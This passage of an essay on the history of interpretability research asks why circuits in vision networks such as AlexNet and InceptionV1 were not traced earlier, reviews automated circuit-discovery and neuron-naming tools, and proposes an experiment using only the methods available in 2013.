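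Following the largest weights does not always work, which is evidence against the view that the job was easy in 2013. Olah and colleagues found the wheels, windows and car body this way, but a researcher who tried it on other neurons near the output might have found nothing and given up. This problem is weaker evidence against early success with curves, where weights are much easier to read.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It labelled traffic lights correctly only 3% of the time when the images had added text naming the opposite colour. After the team removed a circuit that detects text, accuracy rose to 87%. This result comes closer to the practical use that critics had demanded, though the researchers devised the traffic-light test themselves. It also shows that a circuit can be useful before anyone can explain it, since the program had identified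 which neurons to remove but not how they recognise letters.

### A smaller network for each category

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended Hamblin's method to all 1,000 of AlexNet's output categories. Their program scores each weight and deletes the lowest-scoring ones until the circuit misclassifies too many pictures. Four pictures per category were enough to produce a stable ranking of the weights.

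Average accuracy was 52.3% before pruning and 47.5% afterwards, so the circuits kept about nine tenths of it. Andrade and Konkle give an average sparsity of 45.3%, which could be the share of weights removed or the share kept. Either way, roughly half of AlexNet's 60 million weights remain, too many for anyone to read as a diagram. Pruning produces a smaller network for each category but doesn't explain how AlexNet recognises that category.

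For most pairs of categories, the two circuits use very similar sets of weights, but for a few pairs they use largely separate ones. A neuroscientist might use this overlap to predict which kinds of object people find hard to process at the same time, one of the questions Andrade and Konkle have in mind.

### Other networks, and agents that name neurons

Similar programs now exist for newer designs. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) presents one for vision transformers. The program compares a network's activations on a picture with its activations on the same picture with the object removed, and selects the connections that account for the difference. Researchers following *Zoom In* had built such a program for language models in 2023. For a simple task about comparing numbers, it picked 68 of 32,000 connections in a small model called GPT-2. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic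 Interpretability* notes that people had already found all 68 by hand, and describes the program as automating one step of the process.

AI agents can now attempt another step, naming neurons. Bozoukov suggests automated interpretability as the way to understand InceptionV1 as a whole, and cites an agent called MAIA. Such an agent chooses or edits images, observes how a neuron responds, and writes a description. If each neuron took 20 minutes, the earlier estimate for a person, 100 copies could describe all 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 in about 33 hours. The descriptions could be wrong in the same way as people's guesses, and the weights would still need explaining.

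| Work | What the program does | What people still do | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues, 2022 | Selects the grids that one neuron needs | Interpret the diagram | An explanation, if few enough grids remain |
| Rajaram and colleagues, 2024 | Selects neurons for a concept | Choose example pictures, interpret the neurons | A set of neurons that somebody can remove or study |
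| Andrade and Konkle, 2025 | Selects the weights that one category needs | Interpret the result, which is too large to read | A smaller network |
| Agents such as MAIA | Describe what a neuron detects | Check the descriptions, explain the weights | Names for neurons |

### Has automation made the work faster?

If labour had set the pace, these programs should have led to many more explained circuits. That has not happened for convolutional networks. A program has been able to select a neuron's connections since 2022, but most circuits in InceptionV1 remain untraced. Either selecting connections was never the slow part, or few people have wanted to use the programs on an old network when transformers are more important. The second explanation is plausible enough that having so few explained circuits is only moderate evidence that labour did not set the pace.

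There are some signs that the work now takes less effort. One of the two lead authors on Rajaram's paper listed a secondary school, Phillips Exeter Academy, as an affiliation alongside MIT. Bozoukov traced the circuit for left-facing and right-facing animals alone at Miramar College. In 2020, a comparable result came from a team that had spent thousands of hours studying neurons, though much of that time went into a catalogue that all later researchers could use.

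Hamblin's method is the most useful case for judging the delay, because computing its score takes only activations and gradients, which researchers could already compute by 2014. With Caffe, processing 2,000 images would have taken 5 seconds, and computing the gradients perhaps another 10. Even if scoring thousands of grids separately had taken ten times as long, one neuron would have taken two and a half minutes. AlexNet was also one of the networks the method worked on.

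So by 2014 a program could have reduced a neuron in AlexNet to a diagram small enough to read, but nobody wrote such a program. This is hard to explain by a lack of computing power, and it weakens the claim that researchers had to wait for the images of 2017. It does not show that someone in 2014 would have thought of the method.

### What later researchers already knew

Hamblin and colleagues say they made many of their design choices "with these circuits in mind", meaning those in InceptionV1. They knew that circuits existed, what a diagram of one looked like and which parts of a network were likely to contain them. Researchers in 2014 would have had to write the program without knowing whether anyone could understand its output.

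Later researchers could also check their programs against known answers. Rajaram and colleagues could tell that their program had correctly found the car circuit because somebody had already found it by hand. If the same program had identified the same neurons in 2014, the researchers would have had much more trouble deciding whether they had found a mechanism or a coincidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this knowledge could matter. Suppose an attempt to trace a circuit takes 500 hours, and success would help a researcher's career as much as 4,000 hours of other work. The attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 500 / 4,000, or 12.5%. Someone who expects the network's insides to be a mess might put the chance at 5% and do something else. After *Zoom In*, the same person might put it at 50% and start at once. The tools and the hours required are the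 same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the dates could easily conclude that a new tool had made the difference.

The calculation combines doubt with career rewards, and real decisions probably did too. Reducing the time needed would have the same effect as increasing confidence. If better images cut the attempt from 500 hours to 150, the threshold would fall to under 4%, and even the pessimist would try. We cannot tell these causes apart in the historical record, because within a few years the Circuits team published its tools, its examples and its evidence that circuits are readable.

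### An experiment with the tools of 2013

An experiment could separate some of them. Its organisers would give each team a copy of AlexNet, the ImageNet photographs and only the methods published by the end of 2013: gradients, deconvolutional images, activation maximisation with a simple penalty, and the teams' own drawings. Teams could use modern programming software, since the experiment is not meant to measure how much time people lose to old packages. Each team would choose a neuron in the third convolutional layer or later and explain how the weights make it respond as it does.

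To score an explanation, the organisers would change some of the neuron's incoming weights, describe the change to the team, and ask which of two new pictures activates the edited neuron more. The team would have to answer without running the network. A team that guessed would have about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) of getting at least nine out of ten questions right. Some of the pictures would need to activate the neuron only moderately, because people find extreme examples much easier.

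One group of teams would work under these conditions for 500 hours, with no hint about what they might find. Each of the other groups would differ from it in one respect:

| Change | A large difference in success would support |
|---|---|
| Teams also get the optimised images of 2017 | The methods view |
| The organisers tell teams that readable circuits exist | The view about doubt |
| The organisers ask only for something useful about the network | The view about a different goal |
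| Teams have 100 hours instead of 500 | The labour view |

The experiment would not test career rewards, because the organisers would be paying everyone. It would also be expensive. If 20% of teams succeeded in one group and 60% in another, each group would need about 23 teams for a good chance of detecting the difference. With one person per team, the five groups would take roughly 48,000 hours, or 24 working years.

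AI agents would make this affordable, but they have a serious disadvantage as stand-ins for the researchers of 2013. An agent trained on recent text has probably read about curve detectors, and telling it to ignore them would not remove that knowledge. Human volunteers from the field have the same problem. The organisers could use a language model trained only on text from before 2014, but it might be too weak to do the research. They could also replace AlexNet with a network trained on something unfamiliar, so that nobody could copy a known circuit, but participants would still know that other networks contain circuits.

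Agents that know about circuits could still settle part of the question. If they failed with the tools of 2013 and succeeded with those of 2017, that would be strong evidence for the methods view, because they would have failed despite knowing what to look for. If they succeeded with the tools of 2013, the missing images could not have been an absolute barrier, but we still would not know whether a researcher who expected to find a mess would have tried.

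Two results make it seem more likely that the older tools would have worked. Hamblin's 13-grid diagram came from AlexNet, although the team also had modern images to label it with. In tests by Borowski's team, people did better with ordinary photographs than with optimised images.
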